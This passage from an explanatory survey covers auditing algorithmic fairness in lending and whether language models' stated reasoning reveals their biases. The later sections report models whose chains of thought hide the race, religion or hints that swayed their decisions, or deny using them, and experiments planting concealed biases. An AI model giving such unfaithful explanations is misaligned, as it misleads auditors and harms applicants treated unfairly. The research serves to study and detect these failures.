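That guarantee holds for a single check at a time fixed in advance. Henzinger and colleagues call it *pointwise*, meaning that at any given moment the interval has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. They give an example in which such a monitor, left running forever, is certain to be wrong at some point. A bank that checks the monitor all year and acts on the first alarm would eventually act on one of those errors. A *uniform* guarantee avoids this by giving a 95% chance that every interval in the run is right, but it requires wider intervals. With the uniform formula from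 Cano and colleagues, the interval after 1,000 applicants per group runs from 0.004 to 0.40, which only just rules out equal treatment.

Both calculations assume that the program's tendencies stay the same. Cano and colleagues give the example of two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, where the person tossing rarely switches between them. Heads and tails balance in the long run, but the simple monitor would report a bias with high confidence during the first long stretch. Something similar could happen with a lending program that alternated between strict and lenient periods. An earlier paper in the same line of work, *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023), covers systems whose internal state the monitor can only partly see. Its method needs a known limit on how long the system takes to settle into its long-run pattern. *Runtime Monitoring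 of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) tracks a changing population and gives an interval for the disparity in average credit scores after each lending event. Without any assumptions, no monitor can forecast the long-run rate, because a program might refuse everyone up to some date and approve everyone afterwards.

### When to raise an alarm

Somebody still has to decide how large a gap the bank will tolerate. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, set the limit at ten percentage points in their main experiments. Early estimates swing wildly, so they begin with a prior belief about each rate, γ, and a weight, κ, for how firmly to hold it:

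estimate = (approvals + γ × κ) / (applicants + κ)

Suppose the bank has approved three of the first five applicants from group A and one of the first five from group B. The raw gap is 40 percentage points, but with γ = 0.5 and κ = 24, the estimates are 52% and 45%, and the monitor raises no alarm. A heavier prior prevents more false alarms but delays true ones. The prior matters less as applications accumulate. In a simulated hiring process that accepted half of the men and a fifth of the women, the monitor raised constant alarms from about the 85th time point. It raised none in a fair process.

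Baumeister and colleagues then replayed the COMPAS records in date order, as if the monitor had been running at the time. COMPAS predicts reoffending within two years, so the monitor could not confirm any false positives for the first two years. Once those outcomes began to arrive, it detected unequal error rates in less than a month. A bank would also have to wait for outcomes if it monitored precision, but not if it monitored approval rates.

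Their newer tool, *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026), makes alarms easier to write. A user can state a limit on the difference between two groups' rates in one line that closely follows the mathematical definition. They tried it on the European Union's public database of content moderation decisions, using Google Play Store records for December 2025. The store moderated more than 90% of Italian and English content automatically throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80%, except at weekends, when it approached 100%. The language of the content defined the groups, so nobody had to collect a protected attribute. The figures don't show whether German speakers were better or worse off, since that depends on whether human moderators judged their content more accurately than the software did. Baumeister and colleagues note that fairness monitoring often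 relies on sensitive personal data, and plan to add formal privacy guarantees.

An outside auditor who can only query the system has the same statistical problem. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) sets a tolerance for unfairness and a rule for when to stop querying. In its experiments, equal true positive rates were harder to audit than equal approval rates, and results were ambiguous for systems close to the tolerance. In lending, true positive rates would be harder to audit because only applicants who would repay count towards them.

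A monitor can only warn. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes "shields" that overturn some decisions and are more likely to do so as the record becomes more unfair.

### Tracing the gap to particular inputs

Once the program has found a gap, the bank will want to know which facts about applicants produce it. A common method borrows the *Shapley value* from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among the players. Each player's share is based on the average amount they add when they join the team, taken over every order in which the players could join. Researchers explain a program's output by treating its inputs as the players and dividing the output among them. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) credits Lundberg (2020) with the idea of dividing up a measure of unfairness instead of the output.

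Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, worked this out for several definitions of group fairness. Let v(S) be the gap between the groups when the program sees an applicant's true values only for the inputs in the set S, and takes the rest from other applicants at random. With n inputs in all, the share of the gap that belongs to input i is:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

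The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is how much i adds to the gap when it joins them.

Suppose the bank's program computes a linear score, 0.5 × income + 0.25 × postcode, with both inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. Group A averages 0.30 higher on income and 0.20 higher on postcode.

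| Input | Weight | Difference between group averages | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Postcode | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.20 |

The order in which the program receives the inputs makes no difference here, because income adds 0.15 whether or not the program already has the postcode. The order matters when inputs interact. Suppose income alone produces a gap of 0.10, postcode alone 0.02, and the two together 0.20. Income adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.18 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.14, and postcode gets the remaining 0.06. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets, so in practice programmers approximate the shares.

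Because the shares must add up to the whole gap, it is hard to hide unfairness by making one input look harmless. Begley and colleagues trained a model on American census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then retrained it so that sex had no influence on its output. The share for sex correctly fell to zero, but the gap between men and women shrank only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the shares for marital status and relationship went up. The model was now using these two inputs as proxies for sex, and more than 98% of its predictions on the test data stayed the same.

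*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that a program can violate equal treatment, in the sense of demographic parity, even if each input taken alone contributes the same way to both groups' scores. It can also satisfy demographic parity when the inputs contribute differently. Suppose income and postcode each raise or lower a loan applicant's score by 0.1, equally often in both groups. In group A, the two inputs always move the score in the same direction, while in group B they always move it in opposite directions. If the cutoff for a loan is 0.1 above the average score, the bank approves half of group A and nobody in group B. The groups have the same average score despite their different approval rates, so the bank should divide the gap in its decisions among the inputs, as well as any gap in its scores.

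### Why the shares don't settle whether income is a fair ground

The 0.15 for income comes only from a weight and a difference in averages. It doesn't depend on how well income predicts repayment, or on whether group A earns more because its members are older or because employers discriminated against group B. The bank needs to know these things to judge whether it may use income.

Begley and colleagues offer two aids to that judgement. The first is to compute a second set of Shapley values, for accuracy, and compare the two sets. In the census model, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other input and was also a major source of the gap, so removing it to narrow the gap would make the model less accurate. The second is to declare certain inputs *resolving variables*, meaning that it is not unfair to treat people differently because of them. The method then explains only the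 gap among people who are alike in those respects. If the bank declares income a resolving variable, differences due to income no longer count as unfair, but the method cannot check whether the bank's decision was right.

*On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) points out another limitation, which is that the division treats the inputs as if they did not affect one another. If growing up in a poor postcode leads to worse schools and lower pay, then part of the 0.15 assigned to income is due to the postcode.

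Knowing each input's share of the gap can still help a bank choose a remedy. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) splits each group's result separately before comparing them, and tests statistically whether an input contributes significantly to the gap. Suppose income raises the approval rate of both men and women, but raises it more for men. Giving income less weight would narrow the gap by making both groups worse off. If marital status raises men's approval rate and lowers women's, giving it less weight would narrow the gap and help women. The two inputs might have equal shares, so a bank that saw only the shares could easily pick the worse remedy. In the same census data, under most of the paper's methods, age and weekly working hours counted against women and marital status counted against men.

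### Causal tests for one applicant

A Shapley division explains a difference between groups, but the refused applicant may want to know whether the program would have approved her if she had belonged to the other group. Kusner and colleagues defined a counterfactual test for this. Suppose she belongs to group B, with an income of 0.40 and a postcode rating of 0.50, and the bank approves scores of 0.45 or more. Her score is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.325.

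If the average income in group B is 0.35, she is 0.05 above it. The test keeps that personal difference fixed, since it stands for everything about her that the file leaves out, and moves only what the group itself affects. If being in group B is what lowers people's income by 0.30, then in group A she would have had 0.70. What the group affects depends on the causal model:

| What group membership is assumed to affect | Income | Postcode | Score | Decision |
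|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.325 | Refuse |
| Postcode only | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.375 | Refuse |
| Postcode and income | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.525 | Approve |

The first row amounts to changing only the group field. Someone might defend the second row by arguing that people in group B earn less because they are younger on average, and that belonging to group B does not make anyone younger. The third row fits a society in which employers pay group B less for the same work. The refusal passes the test on the first two models and fails on the third.

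Each causal model must specify which facts the group affects and how strongly, and it must include any hidden factor that influences both group membership and income. The example also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone, 0.30 on income and 0.20 on postcode. The bank usually cannot check these assumptions by experiment, because it cannot assign people to a race or religion at random, and Silva showed that even complete experimental results might not be enough to determine the answer. A program should therefore report the result under each plausible model. In this case, it would report that the refusal was unfair if discrimination explains the difference in pay.

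The Shapley division has a causal meaning here because the model assumes that group membership causes the whole difference between the groups' averages. In the third row, the applicant's score therefore rises by 0.20, with 0.15 from income and 0.05 from postcode, the same amounts as in the division of the group gap.

### Evidence from hate speech detection

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent test of whether attribution methods, which score how much each word contributed to a prediction, can find unfair predictions. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues studied software that labels online comments as toxic or non-toxic, using comments that mention a race, gender or religion. They measured the unfairness of each prediction by replacing the identity word, for instance "Muslim" with "Christian", and recording how much the predicted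 probability changed. They then applied 16 variants of attribution methods and checked whether the identity words got high scores in the predictions that the swap had shown to be unfair.

The better methods did find them. *Occlusion*, which deletes a word and measures how the output changes, worked best for BERT, an older language model from Google. For Qwen3-4B, a small chat model from Alibaba, the best methods measured how sensitive the output was to small changes in a word's vector, ignoring the direction of the effect. Wang and colleagues used one of these methods to flag the half of 4,000 Qwen3-4B predictions that relied most on words for race. Changing the word moved the flagged predictions by an average of 5.02 percentage points and the others by 0.09.

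This is good evidence for a fairly narrow claim. Deleting an identity word and swapping it for another are similar operations, so we would expect their results to agree. Both start from a list of identity words, and neither would catch a model that penalised a dialect or a first name, just as changing the race field would not expose the insurer that charges more for red cars. Wang and colleagues also report that a method's faithfulness did not determine how well it detected bias, so a bank could not assume that the most faithful method would find the unfair decisions.

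Attributions were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. No attribution method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping the words in a few hundred test comments and measuring the effect directly. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model to be less biased also changes how attributions behave, which makes scores from different models hard to compare. Other researchers have trained models to hide their reliance on such words from attribution methods, which is another reason to measure the decisions themselves.

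The experiments also show the conflict between fairness measures in practice. One standard remedy trains the model on extra copies of comments with the identity words swapped. After this training, swapping racial terms changed BERT's output by an average of 0.50 points, down from 3.17. But the researchers' measure of how unequally the model missed toxic comments about different racial groups rose from 10.04 to 18.45.

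Wang and colleagues also asked language models whether each prediction relied on bias or stereotypes. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of its own 4,000 predictions, and these were less sensitive to the swap than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, did better. It flagged 399 predictions, which moved by an average of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the rest. This was still far from the separation that the attribution method achieved. Wang and colleagues excluded models that reason in text before they answer, because their predictions depended mostly on that reasoning and much less directly on the words of the comment.

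## Whether a language model's stated reasons reveal its biases

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. For a loan application, this text might cover the applicant's income, debts and credit score and end in a refusal. Wang and colleagues left such models out of their hate speech experiments, but a bank might prefer them because each decision comes with reasons. An auditor could then search the reasons for signs of discrimination, but would find them only if the text is faithful to what caused the decision.

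### Changing one fact and asking again

The basic test is to submit an application twice with only one attribute changed. If the model approves one version and refuses the other, and neither chain of thought mentions the attribute, the stated reasons omit something that may have affected the decision.

This way of testing language models goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added text to the prompt that hinted at a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the one hinted at, but their reasoning never mentioned the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later work on models trained to reason at length, in which some models used hints in the question while writing that they saw none.

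A single flipped decision is weak evidence of bias, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. A bank that submitted the same file twice might get an approval and a refusal. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that the explanations can vary too. Researchers therefore use hundreds or thousands of pairs and check whether the flips favour one group.

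### Hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. They used real résumés and changed only the names and pronouns, so the same résumé seemed to come from a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against discrimination.

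In a bare version of the task, the instructions seemed to work, and the open models Karvonen and Marks tested showed racial gaps in interview rates of about two percentage points or less. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. Across all the experiments, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

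When three commercial models had to give a short justification before deciding, the gap caused by Meta's description disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in these justifications, either by searching for keywords or by having another model, GPT-4o, review them.

Most of those justifications were only one or two sentences long, so they had to leave out nearly everything. A test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 is more informative because the model can reason at length. It recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision flipped on 63 résumés. It did not acknowledge race or gender in its reasoning for any of those 63.

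One of these résumés appeared under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. In both cases the reasoning included about twenty years of experience, an engineering degree and supervisory work, along with criticism of the résumé's format and the candidate's government or military background. The conclusion for Williams was that the experience made up for the format, while for Baker it was that the format and background might keep him out of the top tier. An auditor who read only Baker's rejection would have no reason to suspect bias.

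The instructions against discrimination may be part of the reason the models did not mention race or gender. Being told that these factors must not count could discourage a model from mentioning them without stopping it from using them. The experiments did not test this.

Removing names from résumés does not remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks also added membership in a college alumni network to anonymous résumés. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over candidates linked to Georgetown or Emory. Race was probably a large part of the cause, because the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal signals for race, which they had located using separate data. A college can also signal other things, such as prestige.

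### Searching for biases that nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks knew which attributes to test, but a bank might never think to check whether its program penalizes casual language. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such factors. They call a factor an *unverbalized bias* if it systematically shifts a model's decisions but is rarely cited in the model's reasoning. "Bias" here covers any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

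For loans, the search works as follows:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts. A language model reads three from each group and proposes factors that might sway a decision, such as religion or tone. It does not see any of the decisions.
2. A second model writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes or reverses it. A third model throws out factors whose two versions also differ in other ways.
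3. The model under test decides the original applications. If it cites a factor as a reason in more than 30% of its responses, the search drops that factor, since it is not hidden.
4. The model under test decides both versions, starting with about 200 applications and adding more in stages.
5. Wherever the two decisions differ, another model checks whether either chain of thought cites the factor. If this happens in more than 30% of the flipped pairs, the search drops the factor.
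6. A statistical test determines whether the remaining factors have a real effect.

The last step uses *McNemar's test*, which ignores every pair where the two decisions agree. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the first version, and c the number in which it approves only the second. If the factor makes no difference, b and c should be about equal. The test computes:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

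A value above 3.84 would occur by chance only 5% of the time. But with dozens of factors, a few would pass that threshold by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the 5% by the number of factors they test. For Claude Sonnet 4 on loans, 84 factors reached this stage, so each needed a probability below 0.05 / 84, or about 0.0006.

### A sentence about religion

Religion was one of the factors that passed. Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when a sentence in the application gave the applicant a minority religion instead of a majority one. In one pair of applications with identical figures, the model reasoned that the applicant's debts were an insurmountable problem in one version and that good credit outweighed them in the other.

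The published result covers 2,500 applications. Counts of b = 221 and c = 129 would roughly fit it:

- The difference is 221 − 129 = 92 applications, or 3.7% of 2,500.
- The test gives 92² / 350 = 24.2, which would occur by chance about once in a million times.

The model's reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped pairs, but some of the flips were probably random. If chance produced equal numbers of flips in each direction, it would account for 258 of the 350 flips in this illustration, and religion for the other 92. A perfectly faithful model would then cite religion in only 26% of the flipped pairs, and the search would still report an unverbalized bias. The measured 12.4% is about 43 pairs. Even if religion changed the decision in all 43, the reasoning would have omitted it in more than half of the 92 pairs.

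Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed a loan application from a janitor who wanted to buy a motorcycle and reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model called the income exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved the loan. Across 1,490 applications, the approval rate was 6.0 percentage points higher for minority applicants, but the model's reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the pairs where changing the ethnicity changed the decision.

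### Which factors the models left out

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They found 52 biases that the models did not mention in their stated reasons, with an average effect of 3.4 points. Some of these biases come from different versions of the same test, such as changing a pronoun and changing a first name, so there are fewer than 52 separate preferences.

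Every gender bias that Arcuschin and colleagues detected favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. They hypothesise that companies may overcorrect when they train models to avoid harming disadvantaged groups. Applicants from the majority could still have a legitimate complaint, but they would not find evidence for it in the model's stated reasoning.

The search also found factors that earlier audits had not tested for. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured loan applications written in formal language. One refused a man who wrote casually about wanting a nice vacation, and its response described the trip as a significant red flag. It approved him when the same request was worded formally. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't list Spanish as a requirement.

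Some of the smaller effects are uncertain. For 17 of the 52 effects, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The intervals are wide partly because the method treats the two versions as separate samples rather than as pairs. When the researchers repeated the loan search five times on one Gemma model, they found a gender bias every time but an ethnic bias only twice, and neither bias reversed direction.

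Models cited most of the factors that the search proposed. For Claude Sonnet 4 on loans, the 152 factors ended up as follows:

| Result | Number of factors |
|---|---|
| Cited in more than 30% of ordinary decisions | 68 |
| Cited in more than 30% of flipped pairs | 59 |
| No significant effect | 22 |
| Unverbalized bias | 3 |

Models often cited factors with large effects. In one hiring test, a candidate with an address in the employer's city did 20 points better than one in a distant country, and the reasoning mentioned location in every pair where the decision flipped. Whether a model cited a factor also depended on the task. Better English helped loan applicants by two to five points in three models, which rarely cited it. In a hiring test, it helped by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of its responses. A bank therefore can't assume that a model that cites a factor in one kind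 of decision will cite it in another.

### When a model mentions a factor but denies using it

Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as cited even if the model dismisses it as "not a factor". xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often mentions demographic details that other models leave out. In loan decisions, it sometimes describes them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If those details affected the decision anyway, the chain of thought would be false, but the search would not report them as an unverbalized bias.

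In university admissions, the search found no unverbalized biases in Grok, but it had already dropped 69 of the 79 factors because they appeared so often in Grok's ordinary responses. Arcuschin and colleagues write that the underlying biases still exist. A convincing but false assurance that religion played no part could be worse for an applicant than no explanation.

The 30% threshold has a similar weakness. The search excludes a factor that appears in the reasoning for 35% of flipped pairs, even though it is missing from the other 65%. But most factors are well above or below the threshold, so moving it to 20% or 40% would change the outcome for only about one in twenty.

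Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in a Gemma model to see what the search misses. In 40 cases they instructed the model to favour certain applicants and keep this out of its stated reasoning, and in another 40 they instructed it to favour them openly. The search found 34 of the hidden biases and correctly dropped all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the checking model misclassified ordinary financial language as a mention of the factor. The method is therefore more likely to overlook a hidden bias than to report an open one as hidden. It also can't find a factor that no model proposes.

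### Whether training in reasoning makes a difference

Models trained specifically to reason may disclose more about what influences their answers, at least when the influence is a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. In an earlier experiment by Chua and Evans, reasoning models acknowledged the influence of such hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for ordinary models.

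Arcuschin and colleagues found no such advantage in loan decisions. They compared QwQ-32B with an ordinary model built on the same base. Each had three unverbalized biases, and each cited about 97% of the factors that significantly affected its decisions. Their biases differed, however. For example, QwQ-32B favoured women, while the ordinary model preferred formal language. A preference picked up in training may be harder for a model to put into words than a remark about a professor, which is a distinct piece of text it can point to.

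Oversight of this kind may also be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release model tests.

### Whether biased answers come with biased reasoning

An auditor might instead look for prejudice in a model's stated reasoning, hoping to find it where the decisions are biased. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, tested whether the two occur together in five small open models, using questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. In an example of the type, two people of different races go to a restaurant, the restaurant blows up, and the model has to say who blew it up. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

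Rajwal and colleagues had a larger model judge whether each chain of thought was biased, then measured the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always occur together, and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlation was below 0.6 for every model tested and every kind of bias, so they conclude that models that make biased decisions do not always show bias in their reasoning.

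For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, bias in the reasoning was moderately correlated with the answers, with coefficients from about 0.30 to 0.56. Squaring these suggests that bias in the reasoning accounts for between 9% and 31% of the variation in the answers, which makes the reasoning useful as a warning sign but unreliable as a test.

The method may also understate the connection. Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased. Some questions contain enough information to identify the culprit, and a model that answered "not enough information" to one of these would count as biased even if it was only being too cautious. Such mistakes lower the correlation even though they don't reflect hidden prejudice.

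When the researchers put a model's own unbiased reasoning into its prompt, its answers generally improved, and biased reasoning made them worse. But a decision can be biased even when the reasoning contains no prejudice. For example, a reader would see nothing prejudiced in the reasoning about Todd Baker's résumé format.

### Evidence that explanations help predict decisions

The tests so far were designed to find what explanations leave out. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much useful information explanations contain, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

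Suppose a model refuses an applicant and blames high debts. An observer who reads this should be better able to predict its decision on a similar applicant with lower debts. Mayne and colleagues used five other language models as observers. Each observer saw a case, the model's answer and a second case that differed in at most two respects. It predicted the answer to the second case without the explanation and then again with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

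score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%.

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models across 7,000 pairs of cases in areas such as health, business and ethics. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%. These scores are better than they may look, because no explanation can predict random variation in a model's answers. This variation limited one model, which scored 36%, to a maximum of 78%.

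Much of the observers' gain may have come from having any sensible explanation at all. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the scores fell only slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The remaining advantage of a model's own explanations was small but appeared in all five model families, which is relevant to whether models can observe their own processing.

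Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, sparing the women again, which the stated principle could not explain.

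In a task about predicting people's incomes, Mayne and colleagues found that misleading explanations were more common when the second person had a different education or occupation, but not when the person had a different sex, race or age, which are protected attributes. They conclude that the models mainly struggled to describe how they used complicated information, and were not concealing social bias.

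This is compatible with the loan results, because the score is an average. If religion changed four decisions in a hundred, an observer who knew how the model weighs debts and income could still predict nearly all the rest, so omitting religion from the explanations would hardly lower the score. A bank's explanations could therefore give applicants a fair idea of how to improve their chances and still omit the discrimination that affects a few of them. Mayne and colleagues caution that an average may not be enough assurance where safety depends on the worst cases.

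### Supplying the fact that a model calls missing

The stated reason for a refusal is sometimes that the applicant lacks something, such as proof of employment. The bank can check such a reason by adding the document and running the model again, which is the erasure test in reverse. As in that test, a second refusal is evidence against the stated reason, but not proof.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this test on quiz questions. The "candidates" were possible answers, each with a short profile. In one example, a model had to say which film's director died later. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its choice.

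The results were mixed over many questions. When three small open models chose among four answers, supplying the missing fact had a clear effect. In cases where only one of the two sentences changed the model's choice, it was the relevant sentence about 3.6 times as often as the other one. This result held when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. But the effect was not statistically significant with three other models, or when the original three chose among six answers.

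The strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had criticised than when it went into a profile the model had not mentioned. Editing a profile can therefore make a model more likely to choose it, whatever text is added. If a bank added proof of employment to an application and the model then approved it, the bank would also need to try adding an irrelevant document before concluding that the model's stated reason was the real one.

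Rastogi also found many reasons that could be checked without such an experiment. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific missing fact, the fact was already in the profile. An applicant whose refusal letter cites missing proof of employment can check whether she sent it.

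## Whether a model can observe its own decision process

The bank's program might correctly report that an applicant's debts counted most without having observed its own processing. It could have guessed from general knowledge about banking, inferred the pattern from earlier refusals in the same conversation, or repeated a description in its training text of how it weighs debts.

Guessing why a program made a decision works well as long as the program decides the way lenders usually do. When Mayne and colleagues swapped a model's explanations for those of another model that had given the same answer, observers predicted the first model's decisions almost as well. But if the program marks people down for their religion, an explanation based on common sense will still cite their debts. A report can expose this discrimination only if it would have been different had religion carried a different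 weight.

### The causal requirement

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a model's statement about itself as introspection if it accurately describes something inside the model that helped cause the statement. They apply this definition to two conversations with Google's Gemini models.

Comșa and Shanahan discuss a case in which Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and described its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing. They think Gemini was most likely imitating human writers' accounts of how they work, which are common in training text.

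Comșa and Shanahan also asked Gemini whether its sampling temperature was high or low. This setting controls how random a model's output is, and the model cannot read it directly. At a low setting, Gemini noted that its answers had been consistent and not very creative, and correctly estimated that the temperature was low. At a high setting, it did not answer the same question accurately. Comșa and Shanahan accept the correct answer as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature had affected the text, which in turn affected the estimate.

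Anyone reading the same text could have made that estimate. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore sets a stricter condition, under which the causal link must stay inside the model and not pass through its written output. This suits the bank better, because a program that works out its reasons by reading its past refusals has no better evidence than an auditor with the same log.

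### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

If a model has inside information about itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model that has studied the same behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* with questions about hypothetical answers. For example, they asked what the second letter of a model's answer would be if it continued a list of countries. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to answer such questions about itself, and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. Then they reversed the roles.

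| Whose behaviour | Llama's predictions correct | GPT-4o's predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage doesn't come from one of them being more capable. Training GPT-4o on more examples did not close the gap, since its accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. When Binder and colleagues retrained GPT-4o to behave differently, without including any new questions about itself, its predictions matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (35.4% against 21.7%).

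A test for introspection can compare how well a model's reports about itself match its internal predictions with how well another model's reports match them. A fair comparison has to account for how similar the two models' internal predictions are. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for this similarity, which explained most of the apparent advantage of self-report in its tests of judgments about language.

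A model could also do well on this test in a simple way, by working out internally what it would answer and then reporting the second letter, which Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. This would give the model access to what it is going to decide, but not to why. A bank can already find out what its program would do with a different application by submitting one.

Models' advantage in predicting their own behavior also disappeared on a question closer to bias, which was whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change a model's answer. In Binder and colleagues' test, Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

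### Training in a preference and asking about it

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested reports about reasons. They made up preferences for 100 characters and gave each character one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chooses between two condos that differ in the same five attributes. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random weight ω between −100 and 100. With the attributes a on a common scale, the character picks the option with the higher score:

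score = ω<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + ω<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + ω<sub>3</sub>a<sub>3</sub> + ω<sub>4</sub>a<sub>4</sub> + ω<sub>5</sub>a<sub>5</sub>

Here is an invented example, with each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Attribute | Macbeth's weight | Condo A | Condo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ceiling height | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Walkability | 80 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Natural light | −10 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
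| Quiet | 40 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Score** | | **0** | **54** |

Many buyers would choose condo A, which is bigger, brighter and quieter, but Macbeth chooses condo B because the random draw made space and light count against a home.

The experiment then had four steps:

1. The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training examples showed the options and the choice, but never the weights.
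2. They had each trained model make 50 new choices for each character. With logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict a series of choices, they estimated the weights the model was actually using. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.
3. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without letting it state a choice.
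4. They compared the reported weights with the actual ones.

The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

Because the weights were random, the model could not work them out from common sense. Common sense suggests that Macbeth would like large condos, but the random draw was as likely to make him prefer small ones. Guessing could still have helped a little if the training had left some of the model's ordinary preferences in place, so Plunkett and colleagues asked the untrained models the same questions. The untrained models' answers correlated with the trained models' actual weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The model also could not infer its preferences from its own choices, because it never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation.

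The experiment does not rule out that training on Macbeth's choices also taught the model to describe Macbeth as someone who dislikes space. The model could then answer the question without inspecting its decision process. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspect. A bank could still use such reports, but it would have to check them again after every update, since new training might change the decisions without changing the stored description.

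A correlation of 0.54 is also fairly loose. If weights and reports both followed bell curves, a report would get the direction of a weight right about two times in three, and an auditor would want to know whether a program favours a religion or penalises it. After the researchers further trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports about preferences that had not been trained into the models also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, although common sense could have contributed to those reports. The best result for people in comparable studies is about 0.80.

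### Accurate choices before accurate reports

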